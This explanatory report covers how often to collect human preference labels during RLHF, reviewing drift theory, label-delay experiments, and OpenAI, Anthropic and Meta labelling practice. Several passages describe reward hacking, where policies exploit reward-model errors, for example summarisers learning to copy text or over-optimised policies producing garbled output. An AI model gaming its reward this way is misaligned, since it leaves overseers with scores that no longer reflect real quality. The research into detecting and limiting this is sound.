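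In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested different splits of a fixed annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They varied the share for fine-tuning from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, mostly with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful answers.

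They looked for all the splits that came close to the best one. If P(r) is the model's performance with share r, the near-optimal region at tolerance ε contains every r for which

P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × (highest P)

For example, if the best split scores 80 and the tolerance is 10%, the region includes every split that scores at least 72. At this tolerance, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

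The choice of split can still matter, because a 10% loss can be large. Wang and colleagues also checked how often an even split came within 5% of the best result for three combinations of task and model family. It did so in only 20%, 40% and 60% of cases, and came within 10% in 70%, 70% and 100% of cases.

As Wang and colleagues warn, some of the flatness may also come from models that had little left to learn. One model with 7 billion parameters scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before training and only about 2.3 after. A score within 10% of 2.3 can be as low as 2.07, barely above the untrained model's, so almost any split would count as near-optimal.

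The region also shrank when they measured the budget in computing time, which made each second-stage example use about twice as much of the budget as a fine-tuning example. On mathematics, the smallest model then had just one near-optimal split, even at a tolerance of 10%.

None of these runs varied the age of human labels. Most used an existing set of preferences and added no new labels on the current policy's outputs. Others trained on the current policy's outputs, but these were scored automatically. The study therefore helps a developer decide which kind of data to buy, but not how often to collect new labels.

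### Does timing matter little, or are the tests too easy?

The robot tests may be too easy to distinguish a good schedule from a bad one. In B-Pref, the learned rewards matched the true rewards reasonably well, so there was probably little reward hacking for late labels to correct. In LEMUR, the policies did well without any labels on their own behaviour. A task can also be too hard. PEBBLE and QPA scored 30 and 6 out of 1,000 on the humanoid task, and when scores are that low, a better schedule may make no visible difference.

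Ten runs per schedule can also miss moderate effects. With that many runs, the chance of detecting a difference between two schedules reaches 80% only when the true gap is about 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation were 100 points, the comparison would usually fail to detect a 50-point improvement.

The effect of timing can still show up with simulated robots and an error-free labeller. Christiano and colleagues used both, and their policies performed poorly when all 700 labels came at the start. Lee and colleagues tested less extreme schedules, since even their declining one ended at more than half the constant rate.

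The two results fit together if moving some labels earlier or later barely affects performance but having none on later behaviour greatly reduces it. How far labels can be moved earlier before performance drops sharply probably depends on what the early clips contain. Christiano and colleagues' early clips showed a policy acting at random, whereas LEMUR's showed one that had deliberately sought out new situations. Such exploration may reveal most of the ways a simple robot can move, but it is much less likely to reveal everything a language model might later write.

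To find out how early labelling can stop, researchers could keep the total number of labels the same but stop labelling after a quarter, half or three quarters of training. They would need a labeller that makes mistakes and a task on which the policy's behaviour still changes late in the run.

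## What theory says about learning a moving target

In theory, how far labelling can fall late in training depends on what is changing. If people's judgement stays fixed and the reward model can match it exactly, the number of labels needed hardly grows with the length of training. If the right answers keep changing, labelling can slow only as fast as those changes do.

### Asking only when plausible reward functions disagree

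Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, study a fixed target. In each round of training, the latest policy and the policy from the round before each produce a stretch of behaviour. An algorithm then decides whether to ask a person which is better:

1. From the labels so far, it works out which reward functions are still plausible.
2. It draws two of them at random. Each predicts how much better one stretch is than the other.
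3. It repeats the draw many times and averages the gap between the two predictions.
4. It asks for a label only if the average gap is larger than a threshold, ε.

Suppose the reward is a robot's speed times an unknown weight, and the two stretches always differ by one unit of speed. Before any labels, the plausible weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a simplified version of the algorithm, n labels reduce this to 1/√(n + 1), and two weights drawn at random then differ by about 1.13/√(n + 1) on average. The algorithm stops after 127 labels if ε = 0.1 and after 509 if ε = 0.05.

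After that, the algorithm needs no more labels about speed. If the policy starts to jump, the plausible reward functions will give different values for jumping, and the algorithm will need another 127 labels. A reward with ten separate features of this kind would take about 1,270 labels, whether training lasts ten thousand rounds or ten million.

For more general reward functions, Wu and Sun prove two bounds on the number of labels over T rounds, and the smaller one applies. One is of order √T/ε and the other of order 1/ε², each multiplied by a measure of how complex the reward functions are. Roughly, each question adds at least ε to the total disagreement over the run, which can grow like √T, and at least ε² to the total squared disagreement, which hardly grows with T. The 1/ε² bound therefore depends on T only through logarithms.

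The measure of complexity is the eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest list of cases in which each one could still surprise someone who knew the right answers to all the earlier ones. If this list is short, a policy that keeps changing still cannot keep producing cases that the reward model misjudges. Wu and Sun give linear functions as an example where the list is short, but they do not show that it is short for large neural networks.

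With a fixed threshold, the policy may keep losing reward of order ε in every round. To make the average loss shrink as T^(−β), for β up to a half, the algorithm needs about T^(2β) labels, so halving the average loss takes about four times as many labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues showing that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general.

The constants in these bounds are too large for planning a budget. One of them, κ, is squared in the 1/ε² bound. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, κ is about 5 if the rewards of two stretches differ by at most 1, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. It grows because people almost always pick the better of two very unequal stretches, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

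Under the inverse-time schedule used for Atari, the total number of labels also grows with the logarithm of training time, which is about right for a fixed target and a fixed tolerance for error. But that schedule sets the labelling rate by how long training has run, whereas Wu and Sun's rule requests labels when the policy does something unfamiliar.

### When the right answers change

Now suppose that the target moves. Let D be the share of cases whose right answer changes in one step of training, L the number of labels per step, and d the complexity of the model, which is roughly its number of adjustable parameters. If the model trains on the last w labels, its error rate is roughly

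√(d/w) + D·w/L

The first term is the error from having too few labels, and the second is the error from using old ones. Collecting w labels takes w/L steps, and up to D·w/L of the right answers change in that time. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second.

The best window is where the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−½·√d·w^(−3/2) + D/L = 0

This gives w = d^(1/3) × (L/2D)^(2/3) and an error of about 1.9 × (dD/L)^(1/3). The error depends on drift and labelling only through the ratio D/L, so it stays level if both fall at the same rate.

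The table shows an example with d = 10, starting with 100 labels per step and 1% of the right answers changing per step. The labelling rate then falls elevenfold, as it did over an Atari run.

| Case | Window (labels) | Steps the window covers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 630 | 6.3 | 19% |
| Rate falls elevenfold, drift stays the same | 127 | 14 | 42% |
| Rate and drift both fall elevenfold | 630 | 69 | 19% |
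| Rate falls elevenfold, drift and window stay the same | 630 | 69 | 82% |

With steady drift, the lower labelling rate multiplies the error by about 2.2, the cube root of 11, if the developer also shortens the window. If the developer keeps the window at its original 630 labels, most of those labels will be badly out of date, and the error more than quadruples. By the same formula, a buffer of 3,000 labels that was the right size at the start of an Atari run would have to shrink to about 600 by the end if drift stayed steady.

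Drift may also fall, but more slowly than the labelling rate. If drift falls by a factor of 3.3 while the labelling rate falls by a factor of 11, the error rises by about half.

A developer with a fixed budget might prefer to minimise average error rather than keep error constant. Labelling should then fall much more slowly than drift. For a fixed total of labels, the average of (dD/L)^(1/3) is lowest when the labelling rate is proportional to D^(1/4), so an elevenfold fall in drift justifies cutting the rate by a factor of only 1.8.

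But the choice of schedule makes little difference to the average error. If drift falls along the same curve as the Atari schedule, a constant labelling rate gives an average error less than 1% above the minimum, and a rate that falls in step with drift gives one about 6% above. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues found so little difference between schedules with the same total number of labels.

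The constant rate's error is 61% higher than the falling rate's at the start and 28% lower at the end. A falling rate therefore makes more sense if early mistakes are hard to unlearn, and a constant rate if only the final policy matters.

### Sudden changes

The calculation assumes that drift is gradual and that the developer can predict it. A sudden jump breaks both assumptions. If many right answers change at once, the model needs new labels to replace the old ones in its window. Replacing 1,000 labels takes about 2 million steps at the initial Atari rate of 525 labels per million steps, and about 21 million steps at the final rate of 48.

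*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a mistake bound for one simple kind of model. Each jump adds about √(d/D) mistakes to the bound, ignoring logarithms. A jump therefore adds more after a period of slow drift (small D), because when drift is slow it makes sense to learn from a longer stretch of the past. With d = 10, a jump adds about 100 mistakes if D is 0.001, but 1,000 if D is 0.00001.

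A learner can adapt to drift that isn't specified in advance. Hanneke and colleagues' method searches for the longest recent window in which a single rule still makes few mistakes. After the target jumps, no single rule fits the labels from both before and after, so the window shortens. The resulting error is about as low as if the drift had been specified from the start.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a similar guarantee, and its error bound has the same two parts as the formula above. The difficulty is that a learner with only one example from each distribution cannot estimate the drift directly, as *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains.

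These methods adapt the window, but they still receive a label at every step. A developer that has already cut the labelling rate has fewer chances to notice a jump. If a jump makes a previously accurate model wrong in one case out of five, and the developer needs five wrong answers to detect it, detection takes about 25 labels. Collecting them takes 48,000 steps at the initial Atari rate and 520,000 at the final one.

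### The published theorems

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduce the problem through the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke with outdated knowledge of the world. They ask how well he would have kept up if he had woken for one day each week, month or year.

In their model, the learner predicts an answer at each step and then receives the correct one. They assume that the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, that the right rule always belongs to the class the learner considers, and that the sequence of right rules does not depend on the cases drawn. The learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on recent examples and ignores older ones.

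This keeps the error below ε if the drift per step is at most of order ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). For two simple geometric classes, Helmbold and Long also prove that no learner can tolerate drift above order ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. According to Hanneke and colleagues, Long (1999) removed the logarithm from the general guarantee in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*.

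Solving these results for the error gives order √(dD) with one label per step, or √(dD/L) with L labels. The rough formula gave a cube root instead of a square root because it didn't share Helmbold and Long's assumption that a perfect rule exists at every moment. Under that assumption, the learner can identify a bad rule by its mistakes, and needs only about d/ε labels to rule out those with an error above ε. If even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to measure small differences between error rates, which takes about d/ε² labels.

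When a perfect rule exists, the first term of the formula therefore becomes d/w, and the lowest error is 2√(dD/L). In the example above, that is about 6% at the start and 21% after an elevenfold cut with steady drift. Both errors are lower than they would be without a perfect rule, but the cut multiplies the error by 3.3 instead of 2.2.

*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* confirms the cube root for the case where no rule in the class is perfect. The tolerable drift is of order ε³/d, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the extra error compared with the best rule in the class. The paper also shows that when the rule is fixed and noise-free and only the inputs change, any method that fits all the labels keeps its error within ε if the inputs drift by no more than order ε²/(d log(1/ε)) per step.

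### Choosing what to label as the target moves

Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Hanneke and colleagues' active learner works in batches of about √(d/D) steps. It starts each batch with all the possible rules, because labels from earlier batches may no longer be right. It then asks for a label only when the remaining rules disagree, and discards rules that make too many mistakes.

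For linear rules with evenly spread inputs, both the error and the share of cases that need a label are of order √(dD), ignoring logarithms. With d = 10 and D = 0.001, both are about 10%. Labelling the same number of cases at random would give an error of about 32%. If the drift D then fell by a factor of 100, the error and the share of labelled cases could both fall to about 1%.

But choosing the batch length requires knowing D. And while drift is steady, the number of labels grows in proportion to the length of training, so the labelling rate does not fall.

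Yang's *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* covers the opposite case, where the right rule stays fixed and the distribution of inputs changes. The learner asks for a label only if either answer would fit everything it has seen so far.

Yang's results depend on how many different distributions the inputs can drift between. If it takes about ε^(−m) representative distributions to come within ε of every possible one, the number of mistakes after T cases grows roughly like T^(m/(m+1)). The number of labels grows at the same rate, provided the region where plausible rules disagree shrinks as the rules become more similar. For a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 labels if m = 1, 32,000 if m = 3 and 250,000 if m = 9.

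For inputs with n features and a smooth distribution, m can be as large as n. Labelling can then still slow down over time, but hardly at all if n is large. Wu and Sun's 1/ε² bound grows far more slowly because they accept a fixed level of error, whereas Yang's learner keeps trying to remove its remaining errors.

### How far this applies to preference training

Helmbold and Long's theorem is about concept drift, but preference training mostly involves covariate shift. The formula can still apply if the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, because the best fit then changes with the policy's outputs, as in the copying example. D can then stand for how fast the best fit changes. For the same change in the policy, D should be smaller if the reward model is larger.

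The two kinds of drift can occur together, for example if a developer revises its labelling instructions during training. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* presents an algorithm for this case. Its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error when only one kind of drift occurs.

A more serious problem is that the policy responds to the reward model's mistakes. Helmbold and Long fix the sequence of correct rules in advance, and Yang's distributions do not depend on what the learner gets wrong. Yang notes that if only the size of each step is limited, the inputs can drift into ever smaller regions where the learner is uncertain. In the worst case, mistakes then never become rarer. Training a policy against a reward model can produce such drift without anyone intending it.

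Some guarantees allow the policy to influence what it encounters, including the one for DAgger, a method of training robots by imitation. Wu and Sun's does too, because their policies maximise a reward function learned from the labels. If the policy finds behaviour that plausible reward functions score differently, the algorithm sends it to a person to label.

But this works only if the true reward function is among the algorithm's candidates. If all plausible functions overrate an output by the same amount, the algorithm never requests a human label for it. In practice, developers estimate disagreement by training a few reward models on similar data, and these may well make the same mistakes.

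*Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, 2011) describes a related failure under concept drift, in which a learner that gets labels only for cases close to its decision boundary will miss changes elsewhere. The proposed strategies vary the labelling effort over time and choose some cases at random, so that the learner can detect changes where it was confident.

### A bound for reward models under a changing policy

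In February 2026, Tang and colleagues published a theory of reward shift, in which the reward model learns from one set of outputs and then scores another. They compare the policy's average reward according to the reward model with its true average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is at most

C × √(mean squared error on the labelled outputs)

C measures how far the policy has moved from the labelled outputs. Each labelled output has a ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when people labelled it. C is the square root of the average of these ratios squared.

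Suppose 10% of the labelled summaries were copied and 90% were original, and the policy now copies 90% of the time. C is then √(0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1), or about 2.8. If the root-mean-square error on the labelled summaries was 0.1, the reward model's estimate could be wrong by up to 0.28. If the developer adds an equal number of labels on the current policy's summaries, half of the labelled summaries are copied and C falls to 1.3. The limit on the error of the estimate then falls to 0.13, if the error on the labelled summaries stays the same.

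If only 1% of the labelled summaries had been copied, C would be 9 and the limit would be 0.9, which is almost no guarantee. If none had been copied, there would be no limit.

New labels can therefore improve the reward model's accuracy on the labelled outputs, and labels on outputs close to the current policy's also reduce C. Tang and colleagues derive rules for dividing a computing budget between prompts and outputs per prompt, but they do not work out how many labels to buy or when. They also separate the effect of a change in the prompts from that of a change in the policy, because the two have different remedies.

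Developers can calculate the probability of any output under both the old policy and the new one, so they could in principle use C to decide when to ask for labels. But C grows very quickly with the length of the text. If each word contributed an independent factor of only 1.01 to the average squared ratio, a text of 500 words would have a C of about 12. With a root mean squared error of 0.1, the bound would then be greater than 1 and rule nothing out. Long before that point, the bound could not show whether the reward model had become inaccurate.

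### Experiments with late labels

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much old labels harm image classifiers in practice, which none of this theory measures. At each step, the model classified a batch of new images, then received the labels for a batch from 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps earlier and trained on them together with stored older ones. The labelling rate stayed the same throughout, so the experiment separates the effect of the labels' age from the effect of their number.

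The experiments used four image collections in date order and measured accuracy on each new batch before its labels arrived. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with when labels arrived without delay.

| Images | Task | 10 steps late | 50 steps late | 100 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million photos, 2007 to 2014 | Identify which of 712 places | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
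| 430,000 photos of landmarks | Identify which of 10,788 landmarks | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| 14,696 satellite images, 2002 to 2017 | Identify the type of land | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 33,431 US school portraits, 1930 to 2013 | Identify the student's gender | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

On the photos of places, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with the longest delay, and the first 10 steps of delay accounted for about half of that loss. On landmarks, they accounted for more than four fifths of it. Steady drift would instead make the loss grow in proportion to the delay, which is closer to what happened with the school portraits.

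The order of the images may partly explain the sharp early losses. Botos and colleagues point out that photos of the same category tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent answers. Even a short delay removes that advantage. These figures therefore don't show that a reward model loses most of its accuracy as soon as its labels are slightly old.

More computing did not solve the problem. With labels 100 steps late, extra training made almost no difference on the photos of places, though it still helped on landmarks. Botos and colleagues also tried 12 methods of learning from the newest images before their labels arrived. With the same amount of computing, none did better overall than simply training on the late labels.

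Their own method did better by choosing old labels more carefully. It finds the stored labelled images that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones and trains on those. On landmarks, this recovered all of the lost accuracy at a delay of 10 steps and 87% at 100 steps. On the photos of places, it recovered 33% and 16% at the same delays. The idea is similar to the reweighting of old labels that Ackermann and colleagues proposed for reward models, and it needs almost no extra computation.

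On the school portraits, the method recovered almost nothing. Many male students began wearing their hair long or in an afro around 1970, and Botos and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had relied on hairstyles. The store held few labelled portraits of men with the new styles, so the method had little to choose from. A model with immediate labels lost some accuracy and soon recovered. With delays of 10 and 50 steps, the drop was larger and the recovery came later. With a delay of 100 steps, accuracy stopped improving until labels for the new styles arrived.

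## OpenAI's first language models trained on preferences, 2019 to 2020: from continuous labelling to batches

In theory, labelling can safely stop during training only if the policy no longer produces outputs that the reward model would score wrongly. When OpenAI first trained language models on human preferences, in 2019, its labelling rate fell steadily and reached zero just as training ended. For its next summarisation project, a year later, OpenAI collected labels in batches instead of continuously.

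In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy style or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles.

Labellers from the company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Each label put one output above three others, so it carried more information than a choice between two. Extended to four options, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of picking output A as e^R(A) divided by the sum of e^R for all four outputs.

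### A labelling rate that falls to zero

In the online runs, the researchers fixed the total number of labels in advance. An episode is one output that the policy writes and the reward model scores, and a run had M = 2 million episodes. If N0 is the number of labels collected before training and N is the total, the number required before episode n is

l(n) = N0 + (N − N0)(1 − (1 − n/M)²)

The labelling rate is the derivative of this:

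l′(n) = (2(N − N0)/M) × (1 − n/M)

The labelling rate starts at twice its average and falls linearly to zero. By the halfway point of training, 75% (1 − 0.5²) of the later labels have arrived, and 1% (0.1²) arrive in the last tenth.

If 10,000 of 60,000 labels come before training, the rate starts at 50 labels per 1,000 episodes, and the other 50,000 labels arrive as follows.

| Quarter of training | Labels collected | Rate at the end of the quarter (labels per 1,000 episodes) |
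|---|---|---|
| First | 21,875 | 37.5 |
| Second | 15,625 | 25 |
| Third | 9,375 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 3,125 | 0 |

The Atari schedule also collected about 75% of its later labels in the first half of training, but its labelling rate never reached zero, and it collected about 4% of them in the last tenth of a run.

The reward model stopped changing before labelling ended. Ziegler and colleagues trained it once before the first episode and 19 more times at evenly spaced label counts, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. The retrainings grew further apart because labelling slowed. By the formula, the first came after about 50,000 episodes, and the last that could affect the policy came about 450,000 episodes before the end. The reward model was therefore fixed for more than a fifth of the policy's training, and roughly the last 5% of the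 labels collected after training began came too late to influence the policy.

### Pausing when labels fall behind

In the Atari experiments, the policy kept training while contractors took breaks. Ziegler and colleagues prevented this by pausing training before episode n if fewer than l(n) labels had arrived. To keep pauses short, the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labellers until it had requested all the labels.

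Slow labelling then delays training but doesn't let the policy train for more episodes than its labels allow. The queue does make some labels slightly old. In the example above, 1,000 labels are enough for 20,000 episodes at the start of training and 40,000 at the halfway point, so the policy may have changed a little before the reward model uses them.

The rule only ensures that the planned number of labels arrives on time. If the policy changed sharply in the last tenth of training, that stretch would still get 1% of the later labels.

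### Measuring progress at a constant rate

A falling rate of labelling also makes it harder to tell whether the policy is still improving. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected separate validation samples at a constant rate throughout training. For each sample, a labeller picked the best of four outputs, two from the starting model and two from the current policy. The researchers used these choices to measure how often the current policy beat the starting model.

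Each validation sample measured the policy at that moment, so the researchers could later add its label to the reward model's training data. As the other labels ran out, validation samples supplied a growing share of new labels.

However, the starting model was an easy opponent. By the end of training, the Reddit summariser beat it on 96% of posts, so the summariser could have become noticeably worse and still won almost every comparison. At a low constant rate of labelling, a small decline may also take a long time to detect. The same pool of labellers judged the validation samples, so any copying they approved of would have counted as progress.

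### Why new labels mattered for summaries but not for style

The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained policies, and whether online labelling beat offline labelling with the same number of labels. For the style tasks, the comparison with the starting model uses the offline policy.

| | Happy continuations | Descriptive continuations | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
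| Labels | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Trained policy preferred to the starting model | 88% | 86% | 96% | 91% |
| Online policy preferred to the offline policy | 50% | 52% | 64% | 65% |

On the two style tasks, neither collecting new labels during training nor using more labels made a clear difference. Policies trained with 20,000 offline labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those trained with 5,000.

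Online labelling did better for summaries on both datasets. The paper's introduction gives an even larger advantage on Reddit, 71%. OpenAI's 2019 post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, says that offline labelling "performed poorly" for summaries. According to the paper, the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

The copying helps explain the difference. According to OpenAI, the starting model copied about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries from the post, and about 8% of those in its news summaries from the article. After online training, it copied 71% and 98%. Offline labels would therefore include very few choices between two fully copied summaries, as in the imaginary example of a summariser that learns to copy.

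Choosing well between copied summaries takes some skill, because the opening of a text isn't always informative. The online policy often started its summaries by copying the first three words of a Reddit post, but it did so for only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "so". The starting model also skipped such openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward model.

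Ziegler and colleagues suggest that offline labels were enough for the style tasks because those tasks need very little data. Earlier research had found that language models can learn to tell positive text from negative from a few labelled examples. If GPT-2 could already make that distinction, the labels only had to show which kind of text people preferred, and that preference would stay the same as the policy changed. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty to keep the style policies at a fixed distance from the starting model, which limited how unfamiliar their outputs could become.

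The evidence on summaries is weaker than the table suggests, because training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. On Reddit, a policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. On news, a policy trained with 60,000 labels won 47% against one trained with 15,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance probably moved these results by several percentage points. It could also account for part of the online advantage.

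Even with continuous labelling, the policy's initial behaviour had a large effect on the kind of summary it ended up writing. Ziegler and colleagues ran the same training from a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, but the researchers judged just 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries accurate. Labellers preferred the copying policy on 80% of the posts and 74% of the articles.

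### Why continuous labelling was hard to run

Online labelling combined three processes that researchers normally run separately: collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy. A bug in any of them broke the whole run. To debug, the researchers often had to switch to offline training, fix the problem and switch back.

Quality control was even harder. OpenAI reports that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers often noticed that quality had fallen only after a run had ended.

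The tests for labellers also went out of date. Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, all based on the starting model's outputs. At first these looked just like the real questions, but as training changed the model, labellers could have learned to tell them apart, then answered the test questions carefully and rushed the rest.

In the paper's later check of label quality, two researchers picked the same output out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a hired labeller did so about 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. All the questions in this check came from the starting model, so it can't show whether agreement fell further as the policy changed.

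One accident showed that fresh labels are little use if no one acts on them. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever people rated lowest. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the run, as Toyota assembly-line workers can by pulling a cord.

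Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batch labelling was the right middle ground. With more time for each batch, they could check the labels before using them, and work on the reward model without running everything else.

### The move to batches in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues carried out this plan, training policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, then froze it while the policy trained. They worked in batches mainly because what the labellers rewarded in 2019 had not matched what the researchers meant by quality.

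They also managed the labellers much more closely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* says the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, however many summaries they judged. This removed a financial reason to rely on shortcuts such as looking for copied text. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their judgements. On a sample of comparisons between pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

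Stiennon and colleagues say they chose which summaries to label according to what seemed best at the time. The batches followed no fixed schedule, declining or otherwise. The table shows the number of new labels before each version of the reward model, added up from the counts in their appendix. The last column shows the share of new labels with at least one summary that an earlier reward model had helped to produce, either by training the policy or by picking the best of several summaries.

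| Reward model | New labels | Total labels | New labels with a reward-optimised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 | 13% |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 | 92% |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 | 86% |

The second batch was the largest and mostly covered summaries written by people and by models trained only to imitate human summaries. About 37% of all the labels covered at least one reward-optimised summary. The total number of labels is close to the 60,000 used in 2019, but each label in these batches compared only two summaries.

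The final policies started again from the imitation model and trained for a million episodes on the fourth reward model, which had labels on similar outputs but none on theirs. The last batch of labels included summaries from three policies at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the imitation model. The smaller final policy ended at 18 and the larger at 14. The labels thus covered outputs about as far from the imitation model as those the reward model scored, although two policies at the same distance can still write quite differently.

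People preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. Heavy copying did not return. The larger policy's text had a 46% overlap with the post, on a measure based on pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 49% for the imitation model.

Batch labelling was not the only reason for this improvement. The 2020 project also had larger models, better-trained labellers and a policy first trained to imitate human summaries. Starting from such a policy had already greatly reduced copying in 2019, even with online labelling.

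### Later labels are noisier

As a policy improves, its outputs become harder to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time on pairs from the larger imitation model, but about 60% of the time (with a standard error of six percentage points) on pairs from the larger final policy.

If every labeller has the same chance of picking the better summary in any pair, the agreement rates imply that this chance fell from about 82% for the imitation model to 73% for the final policy. Averaging out the mistakes would then take two to three times as many labels for the final policy. A schedule that cuts labelling late in training therefore collects fewer labels just as each one becomes less reliable.

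Labellers' standards can also change, which is concept drift. An early version of the 2019 project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings tended to drift as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such drift by including comparisons between the imitation model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in labellers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed about the same, apart from random variation.

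### How far a policy can go on a frozen reward model

To find out how far they could safely optimise a policy against the third reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths and had labellers compare their summaries with human-written ones. According to OpenAI, the summaries were best when their predicted reward was about as high as that of the top 1% of human-written summaries, and got worse beyond that point.

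The policy that wrote the garbled summary about gymnastics had a KL divergence of about 250, roughly 14 times that of the smaller final policy. The final policies had much lower divergences, but the test does not show that they stopped at the best point for the fourth reward model.

More labels of the same kind might not extend the safe range much. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by only about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for doubling the model's size. Labels on a newer policy's outputs might help more.

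Wolf and colleagues later tested repeated batches with small language models, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the labels. Reward hacking became less severe over four rounds of labelling and retraining, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Restarting the policy from the imitation model each round was safest, because policies that had exploited a reward model were hard to repair. Stiennon and colleagues had restarted their final policies in the same way.

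Pooling the labels from every round also worked better than using only the newest, but the pooled reward models trained on up to four times as many labels. When Wolf and colleagues kept the number of labels constant by sampling from all the rounds, the mixture did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to have come from having more data.

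## Language models retrained in rounds of labelling

Developers who collect labels in batches have to decide how long each round should last. In a short round, people judge the policy before it has changed much, but every round takes time for quality checks, retraining and testing, however few labels it contains. Anthropic and Meta have reported rounds of one to six weeks. A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment used far shorter rounds, updating the models after every 64 labels.

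A policy can change a lot in a few days of training, so labels can become outdated even in a short round. Developers therefore also need to limit how far they optimise the policy before the next labels arrive.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters, using labels collected in three stages. Labellers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

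| Source of the replies | Helpfulness labels | Harmfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly updates thus brought in about 4,400 labels a week and accounted for 19% of all the helpfulness labels. Labellers preferred the assistants trained with these extra labels to those trained only on labels from the first two stages.

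The new labels covered better replies than the old ones. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both replies had high scores. They give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two good replies tend to have similar scores. Weekly updates solve only the shortage of good replies in the data.

The improvement could also come from having more labels rather than newer ones. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a comparison that kept the number of labels and other settings the same, and they present it as further support for weekly updates. They also warn that their workforce changed during the project and its work probably improved, which could account for some of the gain.

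To test how long a policy can safely train on one reward model, they split the labels from the first two stages in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model's scores and used the other to score the same replies. The two sets of scores agreed well until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that reward model's errors.

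Without collecting new labels, a developer could use this test to decide when to end a round. But both halves came from the same labellers and the same kinds of replies, so the test cannot reveal errors that the two reward models share.

### Llama 2's growing batches

Meta also collected labels weekly for the chat version of its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the seventh 84,388 and the last 249,356. The first seven batches supplied only 20% of the labels, whereas about 75% of the labels in the Atari schedule came in the first half of training.

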